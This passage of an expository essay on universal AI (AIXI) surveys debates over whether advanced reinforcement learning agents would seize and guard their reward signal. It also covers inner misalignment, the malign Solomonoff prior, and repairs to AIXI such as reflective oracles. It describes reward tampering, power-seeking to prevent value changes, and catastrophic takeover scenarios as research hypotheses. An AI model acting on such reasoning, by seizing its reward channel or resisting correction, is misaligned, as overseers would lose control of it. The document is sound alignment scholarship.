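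The agent now does best by controlling what the camera sees for as long as possible. If it just taped a number to the lens, people would notice and shut it down. Even without people to stop it, it would have reason to use more energy and materials to guard the camera against unlikely accidents, such as a comet strike. Cohen says the agent would still act to raise its chance of a million years of maximum reward from $1-10^{-6}$ to $1-10^{-7}$. In an article that The Decoder republished, the three researchers concluded that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would probably be incompatible with human survival.

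The argument depends on six assumptions.

| | Assumption | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would, and uses them to decide what to aim for | **Turner denies the second half for trained systems** |
| 2 | It plans rationally when uncertain, and understands the value of testing its hypotheses | Designers deliberately build an agent that plans differently |
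| 3 | It does not start out far more confident in the distal model than in the proximal one | Narrow tasks such as chess, where "I am rewarded for winning" is much simpler than a theory about a computer on Earth |
| 4 | Testing the models costs little | The agent cares only about its next few rewards |
| 5 | Some course of action would give it lasting control of its reward | People physically isolate the agent and its operator, and it cares only about rewards before the operator leaves |
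| 6 | A sufficiently advanced agent would probably beat less capable opponents if winning is possible | The agent is not much more capable than the people opposing it |

Turner can accept that an advanced system would fully understand its reward, but he denies that this understanding would make reward its goal. His defenders compare such a system to a monk who correctly predicts that a narcotic would feel better than meditation but refuses it because he knows it would change his values.

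Cohen replies with the example of an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to work out what counts as success in each game within the first few attempts. It must therefore treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence about its goal, and it could interfere with anything it observes. He also doubts that a system that wasn't trying to maximise reward could be far better at it than any person.

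This example gives good reason to think that a versatile agent must keep learning what to aim for, but it does not show that the agent would cheat. A player who wants to win fairly also pays close attention to the score, and behaves like a player willing to cheat until there is a chance to alter it. Cohen also assumes that the agent will see tampering with the score as a way to succeed, but neither the monk nor the fair player would see it that way.

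Cohen does not find the comparison with evolution reassuring. Evolution is slow and can only adapt organisms to situations that have actually occurred. Sperm banks are too recent for it to have adapted people to them. A training algorithm with a model of the world could invent similarly new situations and correct the system before it encountered them. He expects better algorithms to be much faster than evolution at discarding policies that fail to maximise reward.

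### Training on many tasks

Wyeth comes closer to Cohen's view in his replies to comments on *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*. He grants that today's models don't receive rewards while people use them, but expects this to change as developers give them tasks that last for weeks and keep training them throughout. A competent system could then probably tell from the updates how well it was doing. Developers might also show it the rewards, which would help them steer it.

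Wyeth's main argument is that developers train one system on a very wide range of tasks and in several stages, and all of this training favours whatever earns reward. A drive to solve mazes is useless for writing sonnets, but a drive to earn reward helps with both. He therefore expects a network that generalises well to behave more and more like AIXI.

In 2022, Turner conceded that varied training could reinforce reward-seeking across many tasks while reinforcing each narrower motive in only a few. But he argued that the same training selects just as strongly for systems that do the rewarded activities for other reasons.

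Wyeth lists three ways in which a system might stop pursuing reward:

- It leaves training, and whatever it learned to pursue no longer makes sense.
- It becomes far more intelligent, reflects on itself and stops caring about reward.
- It never wanted reward, only something that had always coincided with it, and one day the two come apart.

He now worries less about the last two, especially the third. He asks why a change as trivial as a new year, if it could redirect a system's goals, wouldn't also ruin its abilities.

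The comparison is not quite fair to Turner. A system that loses an ability starts failing at its tasks, so training can correct it. But if a system's goal has always coincided with reward, training has no failure to correct, and the system may keep its abilities when the goal and reward diverge. Wyeth is not convinced that there is a problem, but he does not think developers should proceed as if there were none.

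### Inner misalignment and the malign prior

A related criticism is that universal AI cannot represent inner misalignment. A commenter on Wyeth's essay calls AIXI "blind to inner alignment" because whoever defines the agent also specifies its goal. The theory takes that goal as given, so it does not describe how training might instil a different one.

Wyeth replies that a similar failure could arise in AIXI's beliefs. AIXI has to learn how its environment produces reward, and its prior might give too much weight to a false theory, such as one that predicts reward will stop forever if the agent tries anything new. AIXI would then avoid the experiments that could prove the theory wrong. It would still be maximising expected reward, but to an observer it might look like an agent with the wrong goal.

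Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, had described a stranger version of this problem in 2016. The Solomonoff prior favours short programs, and a short program can describe an entire universe with simple laws. If such a universe runs for long enough, intelligent beings may evolve in it. They might discover that their universe is simple enough to carry weight in the prior, and that somebody elsewhere could be using the prior to make important decisions. They would then have a reason to make their universe's output match that person's data, earn their trust, and change the output when a decision depended on it. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, a later essay, credits the argument to Christiano. "Malign" means that the prior's predictions may serve the purposes of somebody inside one of its hypotheses.

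A program that describes our own universe and reads off the data is not necessarily simpler, because it also has to specify which data to read, such as the output of one particular camera on one particular planet, and that takes many bits. The beings inside the other program can narrow down the possibilities themselves by considering where somebody would use the prior for a decision that matters.

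Suppose the honest program needs 300 bits and the malign one 280. The malign program then starts with $2^{20}$ (about a million) times the weight of the honest one. Both predict the same data until the crucial moment, so earlier evidence doesn't change that ratio. These lengths are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Christiano thought malign programs might start with more than a millionth or a billionth of the total weight, which he considered an extraordinarily large share.

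Critics reply that the beings could not know which part of their universe the program prints, because printing a symbol has no effect inside it. Christiano answers that they could try many possible channels at once, using few resources. The beings would probably have only one good opportunity, since a false prediction reduces the program's weight as soon as the real data arrive.

*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, an essay that had appeared by June 2017, considers several remedies. One is to penalise programs that need a lot of computation, such as those that simulate a universe to predict a camera's output. According to the essay, this would probably not be enough, because a program could reason briefly about what beings in such a universe would do without simulating them.

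### Where the idea of inner misalignment came from

The malign prior closely resembles inner misalignment. Someone searching for a program that predicts well finds one containing a reasoner that does so for its own purposes. The resemblance somewhat supports the comment, apparently by Cohen, that researchers first conceived of inner misalignment within the AIXI framework.

The early texts allow a partial check:

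| Date | Text or discussion | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Yudkowsky's selfish AI | It hides its intentions, but its programmer gave it that goal, so this is not inner misalignment |
| 2016 | Christiano on the Solomonoff prior | A search for good predictors selects a reasoner with other goals |
| By June 2017 | *Some problems with making induction benign* | Says that sufficiently large neural networks could have the same problem |
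| 2018 | Online discussions of "daemons" | Researchers ask whether the smallest circuit for a task could contain an unwanted optimiser |
| February 2019 | *Embedded Agency* | Treats unaligned subsystems as a danger for embedded agents |

The term "inner alignment" also dates from 2019, so researchers were discussing a version of the problem in terms of Solomonoff's theory about three years before it got its current name. The 2017 essay is the best evidence that the theory contributed something, because it extends the problem from an ideal predictor to neural networks.

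But Christiano was writing about Solomonoff's predictor, which is only half of AIXI and does not seek reward. Turner's comparison with evolution also leads to the idea of inner misalignment without relying on either the predictor or AIXI. The dates support the claim that universal AI gave researchers an early and unusually precise example of inner misalignment, but not Cohen's stronger claim that the idea began there. Cohen may have limited interest in the idea, having said in the same comment that inner misalignment is unlikely in highly advanced agents.

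Cohen explains his reason in the podcast interview with the example of a game in which the agent must reach a star that has always been on the right of the screen. An agent that has wrongly learned to go right will fail when the star moves. A more capable agent would try one direction, see whether it was rewarded, and adjust. This works only if the agent still receives rewards after training, and Cohen acknowledges that it may not in some of the experiments.

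### Reward as a message

In July 2026 Wyeth and colleagues announced AIXI Labs, a safety organisation that studies variants of AIXI and tries to apply the resulting safety methods to real systems. They believe that long-horizon reinforcement learning agents, which keep learning as they act, converge towards some version of AIXI as they become more powerful, but they say this claim needs to be made more rigorous.

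A commenter on the announcement replied that AIXI solves the wrong problem. The commenter saw little reason to think that the systems developers build will approach AIXI, even though somebody could plausibly define a series of agents that does, because developers use reward to communicate the behaviour they want. The developers of a weak game-playing program do want more points, so in that case the reward matches the goal. A more capable system has to interpret the reward as a message about what its developers want, which AIXI never does.

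On this view, the right ideal is the assistance game that Russell and his colleagues developed, in which the machine aims to satisfy a person's preferences. Suppose a person gives a cleaning robot a reward of 1 for tidying a room. AIXI would value the 1 itself, whereas a robot in an assistance game would treat it as evidence that the person likes tidy rooms. If the robot entered the 1 itself, it would not be evidence of what the person likes. The knowledge-seeking agent had no use for the delusion box for much the same reason.

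The commenter therefore found the 2022 result unsurprising. Cohen and colleagues' proof was about learners for which reward did not have to communicate anything. They also discussed assistance games, but the commenter thought they had paired a learner of unlimited ability with a person who could communicate only in the crudest way. People know that they learn about others only through their eyes and ears, and they still find out what others want.

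Current practice gives this objection some support. Developers first train a model on a large amount of human writing, which may make it easier to predict how the model will generalise. They then reward it for short, separate tasks, which are fairly easy to judge, and deliver the reward through a channel that is relatively hard to tamper with. The commenter expects developers to extend these methods only where the reward still conveys what they want the model to do.

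But assistance games leave the same gap as Dewey's value-learning agent, because somebody still has to specify how the machine can recognise what the person wants. Wyeth thinks it is reasonable to treat the person as a fixed part of the game if the machine has a dedicated terminal for receiving instructions. But it is then unclear what it would mean for the terminal, a physical object, to want something. If the machine judges what is wanted only by what the terminal displays, it has the same reason to interfere as the agent with the camera.

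### What each side predicts

The disagreement is clearest for a system that could take over its own reward signal with no risk that anyone would stop it.

| View | What the system does with the signal | What happens to its task |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, if their assumptions hold | Sets it to the maximum and protects it indefinitely | Abandons it |
| Turner | Usually declines to reward itself, but may take control of the signal to protect its present values | Carries on |
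| Wyeth, tentatively | After broad enough training, probably pursues the reward | Abandons it if reward is easier to get without it |
| Reward as a message | Leaves the signal alone if it has learned to treat reward as evidence of what people want | Carries on |

The absence of risk matters because Cohen expects a weaker agent to behave well. If people would shut it down for tampering, doing the task is the best way to earn reward, so good behaviour under supervision is compatible with every row of the table.

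Seizing the reward signal would not show that the robot wanted reward, either. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner helped to shape the 2022 essay, remarked that an AI would probably want control of the button to stop anyone from changing its values. He classed this as power-seeking, which could be just as dangerous to people as reward-seeking. To tell the two apart, an observer would have to see whether the robot kept picking up litter once it controlled the button.

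## Can the theory be repaired to put the agent inside the world?

Hutter and his collaborators accept that AIXI stands outside its environment, but they and MIRI's researchers have differed over how much of the theory has to change. Soares, Demski and Garrabrant thought that putting the agent inside the world reopens basic questions, such as what counts as a possible world and what it means to choose. Others have kept the prior over programs and the rule of maximising expected reward, and have changed only the parts that place the agent outside the world. A critic in the discussion of *Failures of an embodied AIXI* objected that "AGI is not reduced to building better and better approximations of AIXI". A modified AIXI could meet that objection if the changes supplied what the original lacks.

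### Why AIXI is missing from its own hypotheses

AIXI's hypotheses are all computable programs, but AIXI itself is not computable, so none of its hypotheses describes a world that contains a second AIXI. More computing power doesn't solve the problem. Suppose AIXI had a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that determines whether any ordinary program will eventually stop. AIXI could then evaluate every ordinary program, but a second AIXI with the same oracle would not be an ordinary program. If programs that use the oracle are added to the hypotheses, AIXI needs a stronger oracle to evaluate them, and the hypotheses then exclude a second AIXI with that stronger oracle. Kusum (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* that the same problem arises with any deterministic oracle.

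Adding the rival to the agent's list of hypotheses by hand does not work either. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes what happens when two agents try this. Adding the second agent's policy to the first agent's list changes what the first agent believes, which may change its best policy. If it does, the second agent's list lacks the new policy, and adding it changes the second agent's beliefs in turn. To avoid this cycle, the set of hypotheses must already contain the best policies of agents whose beliefs are based on it.

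When two AIXIs meet, each is part of the other's environment, so the theorem that makes Solomonoff's predictions reliable covers neither of them. They might still play sensibly, but nothing guarantees it. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) illustrates the difficulty with matching pennies, a game in which two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match and the second if they differ. In the paper's example, the players are deterministic programs with unlimited time and full knowledge of each other's code. If each runs the other to see what it will do, neither finishes, because each simulation contains a simulation of the other. Perfect prediction by some other means would be contradictory, because the second program would show the opposite of whatever the first showed, and the first would foresee this and switch.

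Game theory avoids this problem by letting players randomise. To do this, it lists the players separately from the rest of the world, although players are no more fundamental than rocks or clouds.

### A program that does the opposite of its own forecast

Fallenstein and colleagues removed the contradiction with a hypothetical device called a reflective oracle. A program can query the oracle about whether a given program outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$, even if the given program also queries the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above $p$ and no if it is below, but it may answer at random if the probability is exactly $p$.

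Suppose a program checks whether its own chance of outputting 1 is above 50%, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no.

| How often the oracle answers yes | Program's chance of outputting 1 | Answer the oracle should give | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0% | No | Contradiction |
| 60% of the time | 40% | No | Contradiction |
| 50% of the time | 50% | Either | Consistent |
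| Never | 100% | Yes | Contradiction |

Only the 50–50 answer works, because it puts the program exactly on the threshold, where neither answer is wrong. The oracle must still answer yes when asked whether the chance is above 40%, and no when asked whether it is above 60%. By asking about different thresholds, one program can find another's probabilities to any precision without running it, so two programs can predict each other without an endless loop.

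An agent can also use the oracle to make decisions. Suppose action 0 brings $20 and action 1 brings $15, and the agent values these at 1 and 0.75. It writes an auxiliary program that outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{0.75-1+1}{2}=0.375$$

This number is above 0.5 only when action 1 is better. The agent asks the oracle whether the auxiliary program's probability exceeds 0.5, gets the answer no, and takes the $20. In matching pennies, each player's number depends on what the other will do, and the only consistent outcome is for both numbers to equal 0.5 and both players to choose at random.

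That outcome is the game's Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that agents built this way always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every Nash equilibrium there is a reflective oracle that leads the agents to play it.

### Reflective AIXI

*Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) lets AIXI's hypotheses consult a reflective oracle. The resulting predictor is also a program with access to the oracle, so it is one of its own hypotheses. The paper tests the idea on a world that always prints whichever bit the predictor considers less likely, as someone could do to a real forecaster. Solomonoff's original predictor has no hypothesis for a world that depends on its own predictions. The reflective version learns to give each bit a probability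 of 50%, which is the right answer in this world.

Reflective AIXI, a version of AIXI that uses a reflective oracle, can consider worlds that contain other reflective AIXIs. If it learns that it is in such a world, it roughly plays a Nash equilibrium. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor acknowledged that the real world contains no reflective oracles, so real systems that predict one another will have to deal with uncertainty about mathematical facts.

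Reflective AIXI still treats its actions as inputs from outside, so it doesn't address how a deterministic agent should reason about actions it won't take. MIRI's *Two papers accepted to AGI-15* (2015) announced the reflective AIXI paper and a second paper on that question, which Soares and Fallenstein thought a decision theory of embedded agents had to answer.

### The grain of truth problem

Game theorists had already met the same obstacle. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that players who learn each other's strategies in a repeated game end up close to a Nash equilibrium if each player's prior contains a grain of truth, meaning that it gives nonzero probability to the strategies the others actually use. The grain of truth problem is to find a large set of strategies that includes the best strategies for players whose priors are over that set.

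It is easy to find small sets of strategies that contain their own best responses. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes one for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which every strategy cooperates until some fixed round, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. A player who expects a rival to use one of these strategies does best by using one too. Adding one more strategy, tit for tat, which copies the rival's last move, breaks this property.

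Hutter had listed the general problem as open in 2009. Leike, then in Canberra, solved it with Taylor and Fallenstein of MIRI by using the set of all strategies that a program can compute with a given reflective oracle. This set includes every ordinary computable strategy, as well as the best strategies for agents whose beliefs range over the set. The solution combined the theory of AIXI and its limits, which came from Hutter's students, with MIRI's oracle, so neither community could easily have produced it alone.

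The original proof that reflective oracles exist gave no way to find one. Leike and colleagues described a procedure that finds one in the limit. It writes down rounded answers to the first $k$ questions, checks them for contradictions by running the relevant programs for $k$ steps, and then extends the list to $k+1$ questions. If no consistent extension exists, it backs up and tries different answers. Each answer eventually settles, although nobody can tell when. Reflective AIXI is therefore limit computable, which no one has shown for AIXI itself.

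Earlier theorems by John Nachbar had suggested that no such solution was possible, since no set of strategies could meet four reasonable-looking conditions at once. The new set avoids this problem because the oracle can randomise, which is also how it avoided the paradox. The set fails only one of the conditions, which requires every randomised strategy to have a deterministic stand-in that takes only actions the original might well have taken. With an oracle, one can write a randomised strategy that in each round does the opposite of what a different program would do, and no deterministic strategy in the set can stand in for it.

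A grain of truth doesn't ensure that agents learn to play well if they also have to learn what game they are in. In one example by Leike and colleagues, two reflective agents play matching pennies without knowing it. The first keeps repeating heads, heads, tails, while the second always shows heads. The first wins two rounds in three and could win them all by always showing heads. But each agent started out strongly believing that any departure from its routine leads to zero reward forever, so neither experiments. Thompson sampling fixes this. An agent picks one of its hypotheses at random, weighted by current belief, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. Agents that do this get arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium in any computable game.

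That result was about agents that explore, whereas Kalai and Lehrer's players know the game and maximise expected reward. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, published a longer version of the 2016 paper as *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025). They concede that the 2016 paper did not fully correctly state or prove a solution to the original problem, and they supply one.

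Wyeth and colleagues' main reservation about their own work is that all the players have to consult the same reflective oracle. Many such oracles exist, and they can disagree. Suppose two drivers approach each other on an unmarked road, and each must keep left or right. Both keeping left and both keeping right are Nash equilibria. With one oracle, both drivers would keep left, and with another, both would keep right, so drivers with different oracles might crash. Assuming a shared oracle therefore takes for granted the coordination that real agents would have to work out for themselves. Wyeth and colleagues find the assumption hard to justify in general, but suggest that it may be reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind.

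### Two larger departures from AIXI

Reflective oracles let an agent reason about its equals, but only by ignoring how much computation reasoning takes. Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and four co-authors introduced in 2016, takes that limit into account. It is a computable method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. For example, if a digit of π is too far along to calculate yet, the method should come to give each of the ten possible values a probability of about 10%. It treats its probabilities as prices in a betting market and adjusts them so that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. This is close to what Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor said real systems would need. But logical induction is a theory of belief that doesn't specify how to act, and the known algorithm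 is far too slow to use.

Infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Vanessa Kosoy proposed in 2021, goes further and removes the boundary between agent and environment from the hypotheses. Each hypothesis describes a physical universe and the computations running in it. An agent locates itself by finding where the universe runs the agent's own program, and its goals concern which computations run rather than what its sensors receive. The theory also drops the assumption that one hypothesis must be completely right. A hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions that leaves some matters unspecified, and the agent prepares for the worst case within the set. These ideas respond to the objection that an agent cannot hold a complete model of the true world. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter class the approach among the more extreme departures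 from universal AI and consider only smaller changes themselves.

### An AIXI that predicts its own actions

The most direct change is to have the agent predict its own actions. AIXI's hypotheses explain percepts and take the actions as given. Wyeth and Hutter studied an agent they call joint AIXI, which applies the Solomonoff prior to the whole history of actions and percepts. They set out to prove that this agent fails, which others had only assumed.

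The example uses a very simple environment that repeats the agent's action back to it as a reward, so sending 0 earns 0 and sending 1 earns 1. A person would notice the pattern within a few rounds. But for some infinite sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident of the next percept. These actions follow no computable rule, so no hypothesis can explain the whole history, and joint AIXI never settles on the simple rule for the percepts. Ordinary AIXI avoids this problem because "repeat the action" is one of its hypotheses and doesn't have to explain the actions.

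If one rescales the prior's probabilities at every step so that they add up to exactly 1, joint AIXI learns to predict any deterministic computable environment, whatever the actions are. Together, the two theorems show that without this correction, the agent keeps reserving some probability for the history ending, rather than coming to expect the wrong percept. Martin, Everitt and Hutter interpreted this missing probability as death.

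Both theorems let an adversary pick the actions, and in the failure case the adversary picks them by looking at the predictor's forecasts. A real agent would choose its own actions, and joint AIXI might never produce a harmful sequence. If it always sent 1, for instance, the entire history would be 1s, which the predictor would soon learn. So the theorem shows that joint AIXI lacks a guarantee, but nobody knows whether it would fail in practice. Wyeth and Hutter also left open whether the corrected version can learn random environments as well.

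Kusum, mentored by Wyeth and Aram Ebtekar of AIXI Labs, showed that a reflective oracle removes the difficulty for prediction. Her proof compares the predictor with a rival forecaster that applies the simple rule wherever it holds and copies the predictor's forecasts everywhere else. If the predictor kept making mistakes where the rule holds, the rival's lead would grow without limit. But the predictor gives the rival some fixed weight from the start, which limits how large that lead can get. The argument requires the rival to be a hypothesis that can use the predictor's forecasts, which the reflective oracle makes possible.

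The guarantee extends to rules that give only probabilities, such as "repeat the last bit nine times out of ten", and it holds however the remaining bits arise. The expected total of the squared errors is at most

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(K+C)\ln 2$$

where $K$ is the length in bits of the rule and $C$ does not depend on the rule. A 20-bit rule contributes only about 7 to this total. Kusum's result answers for the reflective predictor the question about random patterns that remains open for the ordinary one. It concerns prediction, though, and an agent also needs to know what would follow from actions it never takes.

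### Planning with a forecast of oneself

Elliot Catt and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, had proposed another self-predicting agent, Self-AIXI, in 2023. It predicts its own later actions, rather than assuming they will be the best ones, and picks the best next action given that prediction. This is arguably closer to how people plan, since they can intend to do something next year without being sure that they will. It also resembles reinforcement learning systems that train a network to imitate the results of a search that takes a lot of computation, so that they need less search next time.

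Catt and colleagues assumed that Self-AIXI's own policy would be among the policies it considers possible, but gave no example in which this was true. Wyeth and colleagues used a reflective oracle to construct such an example. Gaps remain in the argument that Self-AIXI eventually behaves as well as AIXI.

### Cooperating with a copy

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, a November 2025 paper from a Google team that included Hutter, developed self-prediction into a theory of agents that live among other agents. It replaces AIXI's environments with "universes", hypotheses that generate the agent's actions along with everything else. The agent can then treat its own actions as evidence about the rest of the universe, including what similar agents will do.

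The clearest case is the one Soares and Fallenstein had used, a Prisoner's Dilemma between two copies of the same agent. Each copy gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Two reflective AIXIs would both defect, because mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium.

An agent in the Google framework instead treats its own choice as evidence about what the other player will do. If it believes with probability $q$ that the other will choose as it does, it expects $3q$ points from cooperating and $q+5(1-q)$ from defecting. Cooperation is better when $q$ is above 5/7, or about 71%, and $q$ is well above that when the other player is an exact copy. This kind of reasoning is called evidential decision theory, and philosophers still argue about whether it is rational. A causal decision theorist would reply that the agent cannot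 influence its copy and should defect to get the extra points.

The theory also explains why an agent might expect others to resemble it. Suppose a program for one agent takes 1,000 bits. Adding a second, unrelated agent of the same size to the universe takes about 1,000 more. If the second agent is a copy, the instruction to run the same program again might take only 20. The Solomonoff prior therefore gives a universe with a copy far more weight than a universe with any particular unrelated agent. The paper proves that this link between an agent and its surroundings holds under every choice of universal Turing machine.

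The Google team constructed the Reflective Universal Inductor, an alternative to the reflective oracle, so that such agents could include themselves among their own hypotheses. This predictor can make consistent predictions about universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor. The team proved that it exists and that agents who rely on it end up doing nearly the best they can by their own beliefs, including their beliefs about how similar they are to others. Those beliefs match the real similarities only under further conditions, so the theory allows copies to cooperate but doesn't guarantee that they will.

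### What the repairs leave out

The complaint that AIXI cannot model agents as capable as itself now has a good answer. Reflective AIXI can model such a rival, and the Google agents can also draw conclusions from their resemblance to one. These results keep the original theory's prior and maximisation of reward, but replace its ordinary programs with ones that can refer to each other. Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach, and the evidence supports them on this complaint.

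These repairs don't address the limits on an agent's computation. Reflective oracles and the Google inductor give an agent correct answers about other programs without accounting for the computation needed to find them. A procedure that approaches those answers in the limit is little use to a machine that has to act by a deadline. The Google team sees a practical counterpart in large neural networks, which predict what people and other systems will do without simulating them in full, and which can reason through a few explicit rounds of "I think that you think". The analogy is reasonable, but the theorems don't cover such networks. The agents in these papers are also still defined only by how they act, so the theory still doesn't cover Soares's games in which computing produces heat.

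The theory handles self-improvement only slightly better. An agent that predicts its own later choices, as Self-AIXI does, could foresee making poor ones and, unlike AIXI, value an upgrade that would improve them. But nobody has proved that it would value such an upgrade, and an agent with unlimited computing power has nothing to upgrade. Wyeth and Hutter call the assumption of unlimited computing power a serious weakness of reflective AIXI, and its main one. They leave open how the agent would treat a chance to redesign itself.

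The repairs have done the least to address the objection about physical damage. Unlike AIXI, a self-predicting agent can consider the hypothesis that its actions will change or stop after an anvil lands on it. Under the Google theory, it might also learn from seeing an anvil crush its copy, since the theory treats similar agents as evidence about each other. However, the theory's theorems only cover how similar agents choose. In all these models, the agent has beliefs about itself, but it keeps following its policy whatever happens to the world.

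Orseau and Ring had removed that protection in 2012. In their most extreme model, the agent is just a stretch of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe, and the universe can overwrite it like any other data. Wyeth and Hutter grant that this seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt the model is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little about the agent.

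## Do theorems about ideal agents apply to real ones?

Some theorems in universal AI apply directly to finite systems. For example, Everitt and colleagues' impossibility result for corrupted rewards holds for every possible agent. Most other results describe what AIXI would do or how well it would perform. A real system may start from different assumptions than AIXI, and it will certainly calculate less accurately. Leike and Hutter found that the starting assumptions can ruin AIXI's performance even with unlimited computing power.

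### A belief the agent never tests

AIXI's prior depends on the choice of universal Turing machine, and in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter looked for machines that would make AIXI fail. Their main example is the dogmatic prior, which can be built around any policy that a computer can follow, such as always doing nothing. It gives most of its weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. It spreads the rest over all computable environments in the usual way, so each keeps some weight and the prior is still universal.

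Suppose AIXI gives the punishing environment a probability of 0.9, and the policy earns 0.3 per cycle. Staying with the policy is worth at least 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. Leaving earns nothing in the punishing environment and at most 1 per cycle anywhere else, so it is worth at most 0.1, and AIXI stays. As long as it does, the punishing environment predicts the same percepts as the other hypotheses taken together, so nothing AIXI sees can lower the 0.9. The matching-pennies players in the previous section were stuck for the same reason.

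The results can be absurd. Suppose AIXI earns a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and the policy gets only every third bit right. A sufficiently dogmatic AIXI will stick to that policy and do worse than random guessing.

Leike and Hutter also built a machine that makes AIXI indifferent to everything it does during a fixed lifetime of $m$ cycles. Each program for this machine begins with $m$ arbitrary bits, one per cycle, and the machine flips the agent's action in every cycle whose bit is 1. All strings of $m$ bits have equal weight, so whichever of the two actions the agent chooses, the environment is equally likely to receive either. No policy is therefore better than any other, and AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties.

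### What is left of AIXI's optimality

Solomonoff's predictor is much less sensitive to the choice of machine than AIXI is. Switching machines lengthens each program by at most the length of a translator between the two, so a 200-bit translator adds at most about 69 to the bound on total squared error given in the first section. The evidence eventually outweighs a bad prior because the predictor sees the data whatever it predicts, whereas AIXI sees only the results of the actions it takes.

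The Legg–Hutter measure has the same problem. One can give AIXI a terrible score by looking up its first action and choosing a machine for the measure that puts 99% of the weight on an environment where that action leads to hell and every other first action leads to heaven. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, while an agent that takes a different first action scores at least 0.99.

Pareto optimality doesn't depend on the machine. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter showed that this property is trivial, since every policy has it once all computable environments are included. If policies A and B differ, at some point they must respond differently to the same history. One can write an environment that reproduces this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever to an agent that does what A does next and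 0 forever to any other agent. The environment is computable because it only has to store a finite history and one action. B does worse than A there, so B does not do at least as well as A in every environment.

It is hard to rule out such perverse machines as unnatural, because it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. One could require that a natural machine and some standard machine can each imitate the other using a short translator. But a dogmatic machine can pass this test if its policy is simple. If it leaves about a tenth of the weight for the ordinary hypotheses, it needs only about 4 extra bits to imitate the standard machine, and the standard machine can imitate it with a translator that mainly has to describe the policy. The test also depends on which machine counts as standard.

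These theorems mean that any claim about AIXI's behaviour, including a claim that it would be dangerous, has to specify the prior. They don't show that AIXI would behave badly with an ordinary prior. Ring and Orseau's argument that AIXI would use the delusion box assumes that it has explored enough to become confident that the box exists, which an AIXI with a dogmatic prior might never do.

### Traps

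Making the agent explore more is the obvious remedy, but it is risky because some mistakes in Hutter's setting are permanent, and an agent may have to make one to learn that it is a mistake. An agent that tries everything will eventually try something fatal, but one that explores little keeps whatever biases its prior gave it. Several weaker guarantees are still possible.

| Guarantee | Who has it | Weakness |
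|---|---|---|
| The agent learns the true value of its own policy | AIXI | It may learn nothing about actions it doesn't take |
| Its average shortfall from the best possible value tends to zero | BayesExp, a 2013 agent that explores more than AIXI | It must take actions that it knows are probably very costly or dangerous |
| Its shortfall eventually stays below a chosen small margin | AIQI, a 2026 agent that sometimes acts at random | It needs a grain of truth and never stops exploring |
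| Its shortfall tends to zero in Markov environments where it can always recover | AIXI-like agents that look further and further ahead | It excludes traps by assumption |

Kim and Lee designed AIQI, which predicts the total reward that will follow each action without modelling the environment. Most practical reinforcement learning also works without such a model, so their theorem brings the theory somewhat closer to practice. They note that no deterministic agent, including AIXI, can have AIQI's guarantee for every small margin.

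The guarantees for BayesExp and AIQI measure how far the agent falls short of the best value it can still achieve from its current situation. Suppose AIQI acts at random 1% of the time, and one of its ten actions always leads to hell, where every reward is zero forever. Its chance of avoiding that action for 5,000 cycles is less than 1%. Once it is in hell, the best possible value is zero, so it has no shortfall and counts as optimal. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent avoids some of these mistakes, but only because it has a mentor who already knows how to behave.

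### Monte Carlo AIXI

MC-AIXI, a game-playing agent from 2011, approximated both prediction and planning. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) describes the agent as combining a context-tree mixture with Monte Carlo planning.

The context trees replace AIXI's programs. Each tree predicts the next symbol from the last few, and how many it uses depends on what those symbols are. An efficient algorithm can average over all the trees up to a given depth. Monte Carlo planning replaces AIXI's search through every possible future with a random sample. With four actions and four percepts, an agent looking ten cycles ahead would otherwise have to consider about a trillion futures.

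The trees MC-AIXI uses are a far narrower set of hypotheses than all computable programs. A tree that uses only the last 24 symbols, for example, cannot determine whether a bracket opened 100 symbols ago has been closed. The trees were enough for MC-AIXI to learn its games. But its designers started from Hutter's equations, so its resemblance to AIXI is not evidence that other training methods would produce anything similar.

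### Networks trained on random programs

In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Hutter, Orseau and Veness, tried to teach universal prediction to ordinary neural networks. They relied on the fact that a universal machine running random programs produces each output with the probability that the Solomonoff prior gives it. A large enough network, trained perfectly to predict these outputs, would therefore make Solomonoff's predictions.

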